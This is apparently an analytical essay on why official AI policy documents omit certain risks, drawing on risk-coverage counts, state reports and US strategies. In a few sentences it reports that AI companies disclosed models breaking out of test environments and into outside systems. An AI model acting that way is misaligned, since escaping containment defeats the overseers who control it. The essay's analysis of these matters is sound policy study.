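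Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of Wolfinger's objection. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but said that a researcher can see the grievance that never became an issue and the rules and values that held it back. For official reports, the equivalent of the grievance is the scenario list and the outside evidence behind it. The objection still applies to the next step, because proof that a risk was real doesn't show whether anyone kept it out of the report, or who did.

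### Strategic ignorance

The explanations so far assume that the people in charge know about the problem, but they may have arranged not to. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance, which she defines in an interview with the magazine New Humanist as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. One of her examples is the pressure that Tony Blair, as British prime minister, put on his attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms company BAE Systems. The investigators never reached any findings, so there were none to suppress.

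McGoey developed the idea in studies of drug regulation. For *On the will to ignorance in bureaucracy* (2007), she interviewed psychiatrists and health analysts in Britain about the safety of antidepressants such as Prozac. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Doctors, regulators and the manufacturer often competed to claim they had known the least, since people who did not know are harder to blame.

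Freedom-of-information laws make ignorance more attractive to government agencies. *Beyond evidence versus truthiness* (Paul and Haddad, 2019) cites McGoey's suggestion that ignorance solves a problem peculiar to democracies that value public access to government information. Journalists can use these laws to force an agency to release a study it has, so an agency can avoid disclosure by never commissioning one.

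Thin evidence is a less convincing explanation for leaving a risk out when the government could have collected the evidence itself. If a government never asks its police forces how they use facial recognition, it can truthfully say in its AI strategy that data are scarce, but they are scarce partly because it chose not to ask. A critic should therefore check who could have collected the evidence, and whether that body collects comparable data on less awkward subjects.

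It may still be unclear whether a gap is strategic. Paul and Haddad describe how regional authorities in Austria either did not collect individual vaccination records or did not share them. Doctors and epidemiologists wanted a central register, which Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands had, but officials said it would cost too much. Paul and Haddad found no intention to stay ignorant, but they still class the case as strategic ignorance, of a type they call "convenient uncertainty". That seems to stretch the word "strategic" rather far. If ignorance can be strategic without anyone intending it, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a gap was not strategic.

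A risk can also be left out for more ordinary reasons. *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people avoid knowing things to escape liability, discomfort or a damaged relationship. *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020) adds ignorance that research choices produce unintentionally, and ignorance that researchers accept because of their values. A laboratory that studies what it can test will unintentionally leave other things unknown, which is the measurement explanation again. A laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous pathogen accepts, for good reason, that it won't learn how the pathogen behaves.

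McGoey herself told New Humanist that nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful cases are never detected. This is the explanation's largest weakness. The documented cases show that strategic ignorance happens, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is among omissions from AI reports.

### Scientists and the "least drama"

Experts may also tone down a report without any official being involved. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued that climate scientists lean towards cautious estimates, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Because scientists value restraint and detachment, and a dramatic claim feels like a breach of both, they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

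Brysse and colleagues start from earlier comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. In its 2001 report, the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. It rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues found a series of similar underestimates and few overestimates. Between 2008 and 2011, they also interviewed ozone scientists and specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet.

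The ice-sheet case is an omission in the strict sense, because the IPCC's 2007 report made no forecast of how the flow of ice might speed up. Satellites and other observations had already shown parts of the ice sheet changing faster than the models allowed. The IPCC could have used the models with warnings attached, given rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Instead, it published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

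Attacks from outside science gave scientists another reason to be cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues argue, however, that such pressure only partly explains scientists' caution. Geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry or political party had a stake in the question.

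In AI reports, scientists' tendency to err on the side of least drama would produce the opposite of the pattern expected from diplomatic pressure. They would leave out or play down loss of control, which is about the most dramatic scenario on the list, and keep police surveillance, a familiar abuse documented in court records. This tendency is best understood as a stricter form of the thin-evidence explanation, in which scientists require stronger evidence for claims that would cause more alarm.

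The evidence that climate assessments understate risk is mixed. Brysse and colleagues report that the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed. They also rely on a small number of quantities, chosen because others had already studied them. The ice-sheet authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had, which is as consistent with ordinary scientific caution as with bias.

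A much larger study suggests the opposite. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and from ten newspapers. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the technical summaries, and the newspapers leaned further, though both stayed within the scientific ranges. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift in the policy summaries at 4 to 13% of the maximum possible on the study's scale, peaking in 2007.

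That report left out faster ice flow, which is compatible with the finding by Galiani and colleagues. They compare claims in a summary with claims in the technical text behind it, so their method can't detect the omission of a worst case that the experts never put into the technical text. A report can therefore stress the upper end of its published range even when the range itself is too low. Still, the study is evidence that official summaries aren't always blander than the science, even when governments approve them line by line.

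### Why a text alone rarely proves a motive

It is hard to tell from a published strategy alone why its writers left a risk out, because fear, honest doubt and lack of space can all produce the same omission. Writers who cut a passage because they were afraid can usually give a respectable reason as well. Bachrach and Baratz thought that a researcher could infer motive from behaviour, as courts infer intent. But courts have witnesses and the power to demand documents, which a reader lacks, and two courts still reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

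Even a complete set of drafts and comments may mislead readers about why a report left a risk out. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions. IPCC authors were more likely to accept a government's comment if they worked in that government's country, whether the comment asked for an addition or a deletion. Crippa and Bayer conclude that academics were looking after their careers, since governments hand out prestigious appointments and research money. The pattern also resembles political pressure, but that should have had the most effect on authors whom governments employed directly, and they were not the most likely to accept these comments.

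They then surveyed IPCC authors, asking them to judge comments with randomly assigned nationalities, and the favouritism disappeared. Crippa and Bayer think this is because each decision could now be traced to one person, who could no longer cite an underlying report as justification. Another possibility is that scientists and officials in the same country share concerns and know the same research. Either way, a pattern consistent with pressure may have another cause.

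Three kinds of direct evidence can improve on inferring why a report left a risk out. Successive drafts, like those that record governments' deletions from climate reports, show what was removed and when, and sometimes who asked for the change. An instruction, such as an order to stop publishing test results, identifies a person who made the decision, although the reason given may be a pretext. Testimony from someone who took part can also reveal omissions that nobody had to order, because the writer expected an objection and left the risk out.

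Brysse and colleagues obtained some testimony of this kind. Jonathan Shanklin, a co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. The sea-level authors, however, defended their choice. Witnesses may hold grudges or flatter themselves, so testimony is strongest when a draft or an instruction supports it. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and a colleague later studied scientific assessments more widely. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, they reported that they found no deliberate deception or manipulation, but that scientists tend to underestimate threats.

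Without direct evidence, a reader can still use the documents to rule explanations out.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational pressure | Writers omit the publisher's own possible misconduct but cover the same conduct by others | Compare how a publisher treats itself and a rival within one scenario |
| Diplomatic pressure | Writers accuse no state, and gaps grow as more governments gain a say; loss of control stays in and surveillance drops out | Compare the experts' draft with the text that governments negotiated |
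| Thin evidence | Coverage follows the strength of evidence, whoever is to blame; surveillance stays in and loss of control drops out | Check both scenarios, then see whether new evidence changes the next edition |
| Division of work | Another body covers the missing risk in some depth | Find that body and read what it has published |
| Difficulty of measurement | Risks with tests or counts get the most space, even when other risks have better evidence | Compare a well-documented risk that nobody can count with a speculative one that laboratories can test |
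| Secrecy for security reasons | Writers name the risk but hold back methods and results | Ask whether the missing material would help an attacker and whether it is already public |

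## Counts of which risks policy documents mention

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have counted how often different AI risks appear in a large set of policy documents. If thin evidence explained most omissions, the best-documented risks would appear most often and the speculative ones least often. The results partly fit this prediction. But most of the documents are American laws, bills and agency papers, and the risk categories don't distinguish a government spying on its citizens from a foreign disinformation campaign.

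### How the MIT and CSET count works

The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that MIT researchers compiled from other people's lists of AI risks. By March 2025 it held more than 700 risks from 65 documents (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating AI*). Its taxonomy sorts them into seven domains, such as "privacy and security", and 24 narrower subdomains. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said the purpose was to notice if everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance (ITPro, *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*). In 2024 the team reported that the risk lists it had collected to build the database covered, on average, only 34% of the subdomains. That figure does not describe government policy and is now of historical interest only.

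The policy documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. The archive normally leaves out general laws, even those that also apply to AI. In October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues published *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a pilot that mapped over 950 of these documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the documents after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. An April 2026 update, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents.

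The model scores each document on each risk. A score of 1 means no coverage. A score of 2 means a brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures against the risk. A score of 3, "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it also describes how such oversight might fail.

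A score of 2 is close to a bare mention as defined above. A score of 3, however, depends on whether a document prescribes measures, not on whether it analyzes the risk. A document that explained a risk over ten pages but prescribed no measures would fit neither score. The scale therefore suits statutes better than scientific assessments.

### The most and least covered risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents across the whole archive most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often cover the welfare of AI systems, risks from many interacting AI agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

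The three least covered risks are the same as in the pilot, but the top of the ranking has changed. In the pilot, governance failure ranked first and transparency was in the top three. The method also changed after the pilot, so this shift is weak evidence of a change in policy. The researchers replaced a five-point scale with the present three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to curb overconfident scores, according to a Substack summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

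Exact counts are available for the U.S. federal documents in the archive. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the same scores for 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table lists 17 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
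|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
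| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Risks from many interacting agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

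Federal documents seldom go into detail. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it reach good coverage.

The counts only loosely match the twelve listed scenarios. Government misuse shares a category with election disinformation. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and military use are all in one category, and power seizure would have to go under power centralisation, which is mostly about who gets the economic benefits of AI. The nearest match for loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals, but that category is wider because it includes any system that acts against its designers' intentions, so 38 is probably too high for loss of control. The taxonomy has no category for misuse by a company's own leadership or for harm from internal deployment.

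With those reservations, federal documents seem to choose risks based on the evidence more than on a wish to avoid awkward subjects. The category that includes surveillance appears in more than three times as many documents as AI with goals of its own. Well-documented cyber and privacy problems also rank high.

Only 38 documents mention environmental harm, and only two cover it in detail. Engineers can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, so thin evidence and difficulty of measurement don't explain the low count. Congress may have left the subject to environmental and energy law, which the archive excludes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage partly reflects which risks have a ready legal or technical framework. Lawmakers already know how to write a clause on privacy or security, for example. Hung and colleagues add that the economic and social risks with little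 coverage involve questions of who gets what, on which the affected groups rarely agree.

A low percentage in the table does not prove that a risk was neglected. One of the federal documents is a single section of a flood forecasting bill, about a hydrology fellowship programme. It would not be expected to discuss coups, but it counts for as much as a major executive order.

### How classifier errors distort the counts

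The MIT researchers warn that their classifier tends to flag coverage where there is none, especially in documents full of governance language. These false positives inflate the counts for rare topics the most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents cover a risk, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 45 of the 50 and 28 or 29 of the other 950, for a total of about 74. The risk then appears about 50% more common than it is, and nearly 40% of the flagged documents don't cover it. The same error rates distort the count for a common risk much less. If 500 documents cover it, the classifier flags 450 of them and 15 others, for a total of 465.

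Nobody has published the real error rates for each risk, but these invented ones show how fragile the small federal counts are. If *T* is the true number among the 684 documents, the classifier reports

0.9*T* + 0.03(684 − *T*).

The classifier flagged 38 documents for AI pursuing its own goals, but the true number would be about 20. It flagged 21 for power centralisation, and almost all of those could be false alarms. For dangerous capabilities, the correction only lowers the count from 123 to about 118. However, the rates can't be the same for every risk. The classifier flagged only nine documents for multi-agent risks, so its false alarm rate there can be at most 1.3%.

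False positives only raise the counts, so they can't explain why a risk comes last. If anything, federal documents mention power centralisation even less often than the table suggests. The classifier could also miss documents, for instance those that describe a danger in unusual words, but it would have to miss about two thirds of the relevant documents for the true count to be 60.

The original test was too small to detect errors of this size. A model that wrongly flags a given risk in 3% of documents has about a five-in-six chance of making no such mistake on six documents that don't cover that risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is under way and that staff use spot checks to find misclassifications in the meantime.

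The figure for governance failure deserves the least trust. The researchers wrote on an earlier version of their site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, that the model did not interpret this category well enough to conclude that it was among the most covered. This is unsurprising, since almost every document in an archive of AI governance discusses governance. The category still ranks second in the current version, and Hung and colleagues present it as one of the better covered risks. They instructed the classifier not to count mere descriptions of governance structures, but they don't show that it followed this instruction.

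Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem. The category covers races between developers or states that lead to the release of unsafe systems. It ranks fourth among federal documents but isn't in the top five for the archive as a whole. Federal politicians often write about competing with China, usually because they want to win, and a classifier could easily mistake that for concern about the dangers of a race. Only 41 of the 251 documents have good coverage of the category.

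The appendix to the federal study also swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons, printing each under the other's heading. This may be a typesetting error, but if the classifier used the swapped definitions, the table's counts for the two categories are reversed.

### Coverage compared with expert ratings

Hung and colleagues examined whether federal attention goes where experts see the most danger. They used expert judgements from a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 specialists answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers between rounds. The specialists rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

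For each pair of a risk and a sector, Hung and colleagues calculate a gap:

gap = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

Here *v* is the experts' rating, which the formula converts to a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* is the share of the documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, so the first term is about 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. A sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version of the score also accounts for how detailed the coverage is.

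Finance has the largest gap in both versions. Its median vulnerability rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven risk domains mention it. Healthcare also has a large gap in the version that accounts for detail. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps, because 392 of the 684 documents mention it and experts consider it less vulnerable.

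These gaps are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. Experts rated most sectors above the middle of the scale, and no sector could appear in every document, so nearly every gap was bound to be positive. As Hung and colleagues acknowledge, the archive also excludes a great deal of general regulation that covers banks and hospitals. The fraud example may be wrong altogether, because the classifier may have confused fraud with weapons. That could explain why four fifths of the "fraud" documents don't mention banks.

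The scores also compare sectors, not risks, so the experts' views on the risks themselves are more useful for finding omissions. They judged that five risks would have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with better safeguards, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. Two of these get moderate attention in federal documents: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The other three (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation) each appear in under 6% of the documents.

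That is probably the best evidence in these counts that federal writers overlook something important. Its weakness is the definition of a catastrophe, which includes economic losses of more than $100 billion. An ordinary recession can cost the United States more than that. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance, which suggests that the definition was easy to meet.

### State committee reports coded by hand

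Laws and bills are an indirect guide to what official reports leave out, because their drafters aim to regulate something and may have no reason to list dangers. Reports by state AI committees are a more direct guide, because American states set up these committees to study AI and advise legislators, which includes discussing risks. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had such a committee and that 18 had published a report. They read all 18 reports, recorded every explicit mention of a risk, however short, and matched each one to the MIT taxonomy. One researcher did the matching and discussed doubtful cases with the others.

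Eleven of the 18 reports mention unfair discrimination. Nine mention disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, eight mention privacy, and two mention dangerous capabilities. None mentions AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, multi-agent risks or AI welfare. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the article gives 13% in one place and 16% in another. Only 16% is possible with 18 reports, and it corresponds to three of them.

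Half of the reports therefore mention the category that contains the best-documented scenario, and none mentions the nearest equivalent of loss of control. This is the pattern we would expect if reports leave out risks because the evidence for them is thin, and it is clearer here than in the federal documents. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, so the committees had less evidence than a writer would have today.

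Migineishvili and colleagues are more critical. They conclude that the committees underemphasise unlikely but severe risks, because 48% of the research publications in the MIT database discuss AI with conflicting goals. But they acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The database selects publications that were written to list AI risks, so these would mention more risks than a state task force on jobs and public services.

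The researchers also found that the committees wrote more about benefits than about risks. For each sector, they scored each of the 18 reports from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI, and again for the risks, for a maximum of 36 points on each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. In agriculture, the committees described several benefits and no risks. A wish to promote AI may therefore explain some omissions more simply than fear does, since a committee that wants its state to adopt AI quickly is unlikely to want a long list of dangers.

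### Goals and principles in national strategies

Strategies from other countries have a similar slant. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one. They left out strategies that were not public or not in English, but counted updated versions separately, which gave them 74 documents. They read these once to list goals, approaches and principles, and again to record which of them each strategy contained. For every entry, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet so others can check the decision.

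Almost every government promises to support AI research (71 of 74) and to use AI ethically (68). Most want to build national capacity (61) or become a leader in AI (59). Far fewer have a goal on human rights (23) or national security (15), and fewer than 30 plan public consultations or focus on legislation.

Faveri and Bhasin didn't count risks, so their figures are only indirect evidence of omissions, but the wide gap between ethics and human rights is still informative. A government can promise "ethical AI" without restricting itself in any particular way, while a commitment to human rights gives citizens grounds to challenge the police. The gap could therefore reflect a reluctance to discuss government misuse of AI. It could also arise because governments regard human rights as a matter for their constitutions and courts. Faveri and Bhasin offer a similar explanation for the low figure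 on national security, which many countries deal with in separate defence strategies.

### What the choice of documents and categories hides

The results depend on the choice of documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 well-known instruments on 29 risks, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). The instruments include the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley summit declaration and Anthropic's safety framework. Alignment and control had the highest average score of any group of risks in this count, whereas AI with goals of its own is near the bottom of the federal table. The two results are compatible because the author selected instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and people who write about the most advanced AI tend to worry about controlling it.

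Counting the risks mentioned in a single document can also make a government look more negligent than it is, because its ministries may cover a risk in another text that few outsiders read. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring all of a country's official AI instruments together. This would show whether a risk missing from the national strategy appears in, say, the rules for government purchasing.

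Neither method shows why a risk is missing. The forum post's author notes that companies leave the concentration of economic power out of their own commitments, and writes, "No company is going to write binding provisions about its own market concentration." This guess about motive is plausible, but a score of 0 can't confirm it. The background of the people consulted might be a clue. Migineishvili and colleagues report that of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. But they don't test whether committees with more industry advisers left out more of the risks that industry would dislike.

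These counts also don't show when policy documents leave out a particular actor. One member of Congress might propose a ban on Chinese surveillance software and another a limit on the FBI's use of facial recognition. The MIT taxonomy would put both bills in the same category as bills on election deepfakes. If American officials were protecting their own agencies, the archive would contain many bills of the first kind and few of the second, but the category's total would still be 130. The archive is public, so anyone could check by reading those 130 documents and noting who conducts the surveillance in each.

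## National AI strategies

A close reading can show whether a government that mentions surveillance means by its own police or by someone else's, which a word count can't. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the word "surveillance" once in its main text, in a complaint about Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". The complaint doesn't mention American police or intelligence agencies.

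Other governments are no more forthcoming about themselves, but they differ considerably on loss of control. The British prime minister and the Chinese authorities have both described it as a danger to everyone, while the American plan never mentions it. The comparison below covers these three countries, India and Singapore. The five vary in size and political system, but they don't represent all 95 countries that have published a strategy.

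### The American action plan

America's AI Action Plan is mainly about building AI faster and selling more of it abroad. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the advisers who signed it, describe a "race to achieve global dominance". Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in it, on subjects such as data centres, government adoption and export controls.

The advisers make only one general statement about risk, in a short passage in the introduction. They want to keep American technology from "malicious actors" and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". AGORA, the archive behind the MIT and CSET counts, lacks this passage because its copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts at the first chapter. A classifier working from that copy would miss the statement.

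The table gives the result for each of the twelve scenarios.

| Scenario | Treatment in the action plan | Who or what the authors blame, or the nearest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Government misuse | Bare mention, of China only | Chinese companies and "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" |
| Power seizure | Silent absence | None |
| Loss of control | Silent absence | Research on "AI control systems" |
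| Military use | Bare mention | Unpredictable AI "where lives are at stake" |
| Misuse by a company's leadership | Silent absence | Developers' "top-down ideological bias" |
| Harm from internal deployment | Silent absence | None |
| Biological or chemical attack | Analysed | "Malicious actors" and foreign adversaries |
| Cyberattack | Analysed | "Malicious cyber actors" and foreign adversaries |
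| Mass manipulation | Bare mention | "Malign foreign influence" |
| Concentration of economic power | Missing actor | Rivals who make allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology" |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Silent absence | None |
| Interactions among many agents | Silent absence | None |

America's AI Action Plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research. It says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. People who worry about loss of control start from the same facts, but the plan concludes only that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, so that the government can use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in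 national security. If the programme succeeds, it will also reduce the risk of losing control, but the plan never mentions that risk.

Two of the plan's goals resemble scenarios on the list. The plan opposes countries depending on Chinese technology and aims to have them depend on American technology instead, which is why concentration of economic power counts as a missing actor. It also calls for the Pentagon to list tasks that AI could take over and, once a task is automated, to "permanently transition" it to AI as quickly as practicable. Someone who feared a gradual loss of human influence would describe it in much the same words. The plan may be right that most of these tasks are dull and better automated, but it doesn't discuss whether officers should keep the ability to do them.

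The plan does cover some dangers that aren't among the twelve, such as job losses, forged evidence in court and attackers who tamper with a model's training data. So it discusses harms, but only those that don't call for regulation or reflect badly on the government.

Diplomatic pressure can't explain the gaps in the plan, because the plan criticises China throughout. It covers a rival's surveillance but omits the government's own, as reputational pressure predicts. Thin evidence and a wish to promote the industry are a simpler explanation for why it leaves out loss of control. In July 2025 no AI company had yet disclosed that its models had broken into outsiders' systems, and the plan argued against regulation, for which loss of control is one of the main arguments.

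### The American documents of 2026

The plan has no full successor yet, but the White House has added to it. Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI policy told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and legislative recommendations followed in March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Prabhakar and colleagues note that the states supply many of the binding rules in the United States, so a federal strategy could reasonably have left some risks to them. That defence of the plan is weaker when the federal government is also challenging the states' AI laws.

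The main order of 2026 is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The order is almost entirely about cyberattacks. It directs agencies to strengthen their defences, sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It describes the wrongdoers as "adversaries" and "criminal actors". It does not mention the other eleven scenarios, even to say that they are out of scope. These omissions matter mainly because the order also determines which models the government will examine before release.

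The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading this part as creating a licensing requirement. Since hacking ability is the only criterion, a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category even if it was very good at helping people make a pathogen or good at deceiving its operators.

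Officials finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Security could justify keeping the tests secret, since a list of what the government looks for would help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to withhold the whole framework, which presumably also covers routine procedures, such as who contacts whom and when.

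On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord that goes further. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models both during training and after release, and make sure that the models don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that this happens. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

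The accord's clause on unintended hacking is the best sign that American officials respond to evidence. It came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own in between. The June order, which also concerns the most capable models, has no such clause. This change would be expected if officials had earlier left out the risk because the evidence was thin. Stronger evidence on government surveillance has had no such effect. None of the accord's four layers of control covers how a government uses a model, even though Anthropic and the Pentagon had spent most of the year in court over that question.

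A fuller strategy may come in early 2027. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that a White House task force will work for 120 days and then advise the president. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, said that regulation might be divided among agencies and that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win". Its members disagree about oversight. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has encouraged some, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow companies down. Sacks also signed the 2025 plan, so he is likely to defend its omissions.

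Anyone searching the new documents by keyword needs to know that the vocabulary has changed. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In Britain, the House of Lords Library uses "superintelligent AI" for a hypothetical future system that could outdo humans at every mental task and that some people regard as a threat to human existence. An American document that uses "super intelligence" may instead be about existing AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions on tax forms.

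### American rules for the government's own use

The United States does have separate rules for how its agencies use AI, which the White House budget office set out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, which affect people's rights or safety. They must test these systems and assess their likely effects before using them, maintain human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric features, as happened to Glukhin in Moscow.

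That is a real limit, but a critic who read only the action plan would miss it, because the plan mentions the budget office's work only to praise it for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration".

The memorandum has three large gaps, however. It doesn't apply to national security systems. It binds only federal agencies, while most American police officers work for cities, counties and states. And an agency's chief AI officer may waive the requirements. The two uses that Anthropic tried to forbid, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, would mostly fall under the national security exemption.

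Division of work therefore explains some of what the plan leaves out about surveillance, but not why it mentions only China when it discusses the subject.

### The instruction to remove topics from the NIST framework

In one case, the action plan explicitly calls for an omission. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, which companies and agencies use as a checklist.

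America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", in a section that calls for AI to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The plan evidently treats these topics as political positions that an earlier government had passed off as risks.

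None of the six explanations set out earlier fits this very well. The text does not cite thin evidence or another body's coverage of the topics as a reason, and no foreign government had asked for the change. Nothing in the text supports the suspicion that politicians, who are often accused of spreading misinformation, were protecting themselves. Plain disagreement about what counts as a harm is a better explanation and should be added to the six, at least for cases where an elected government gives orders to a technical agency.

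The instruction bears on only one of the twelve scenarios, mass manipulation. The plan itself still covers two related subjects, foreign influence through AI systems made by adversaries and forged recordings in court. If NIST carries out the instruction, federal documents will still cover those subjects but will contain less about false information that Americans spread among themselves, which is the kind a government finds hardest to discuss without seeming partisan.

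In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, NIST still described the revision as "in progress", and version 1.0 was still the current text. NIST quotes the instruction on the framework's web page, so users can at least see which topics are due to be removed. NIST acted faster on the change of vocabulary, which Trump ordered on 29 September. By 9 November, NIST (2026) had published a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". But using a new term in a new draft is much easier than revising a framework that many organisations rely on, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that NIST is resisting.

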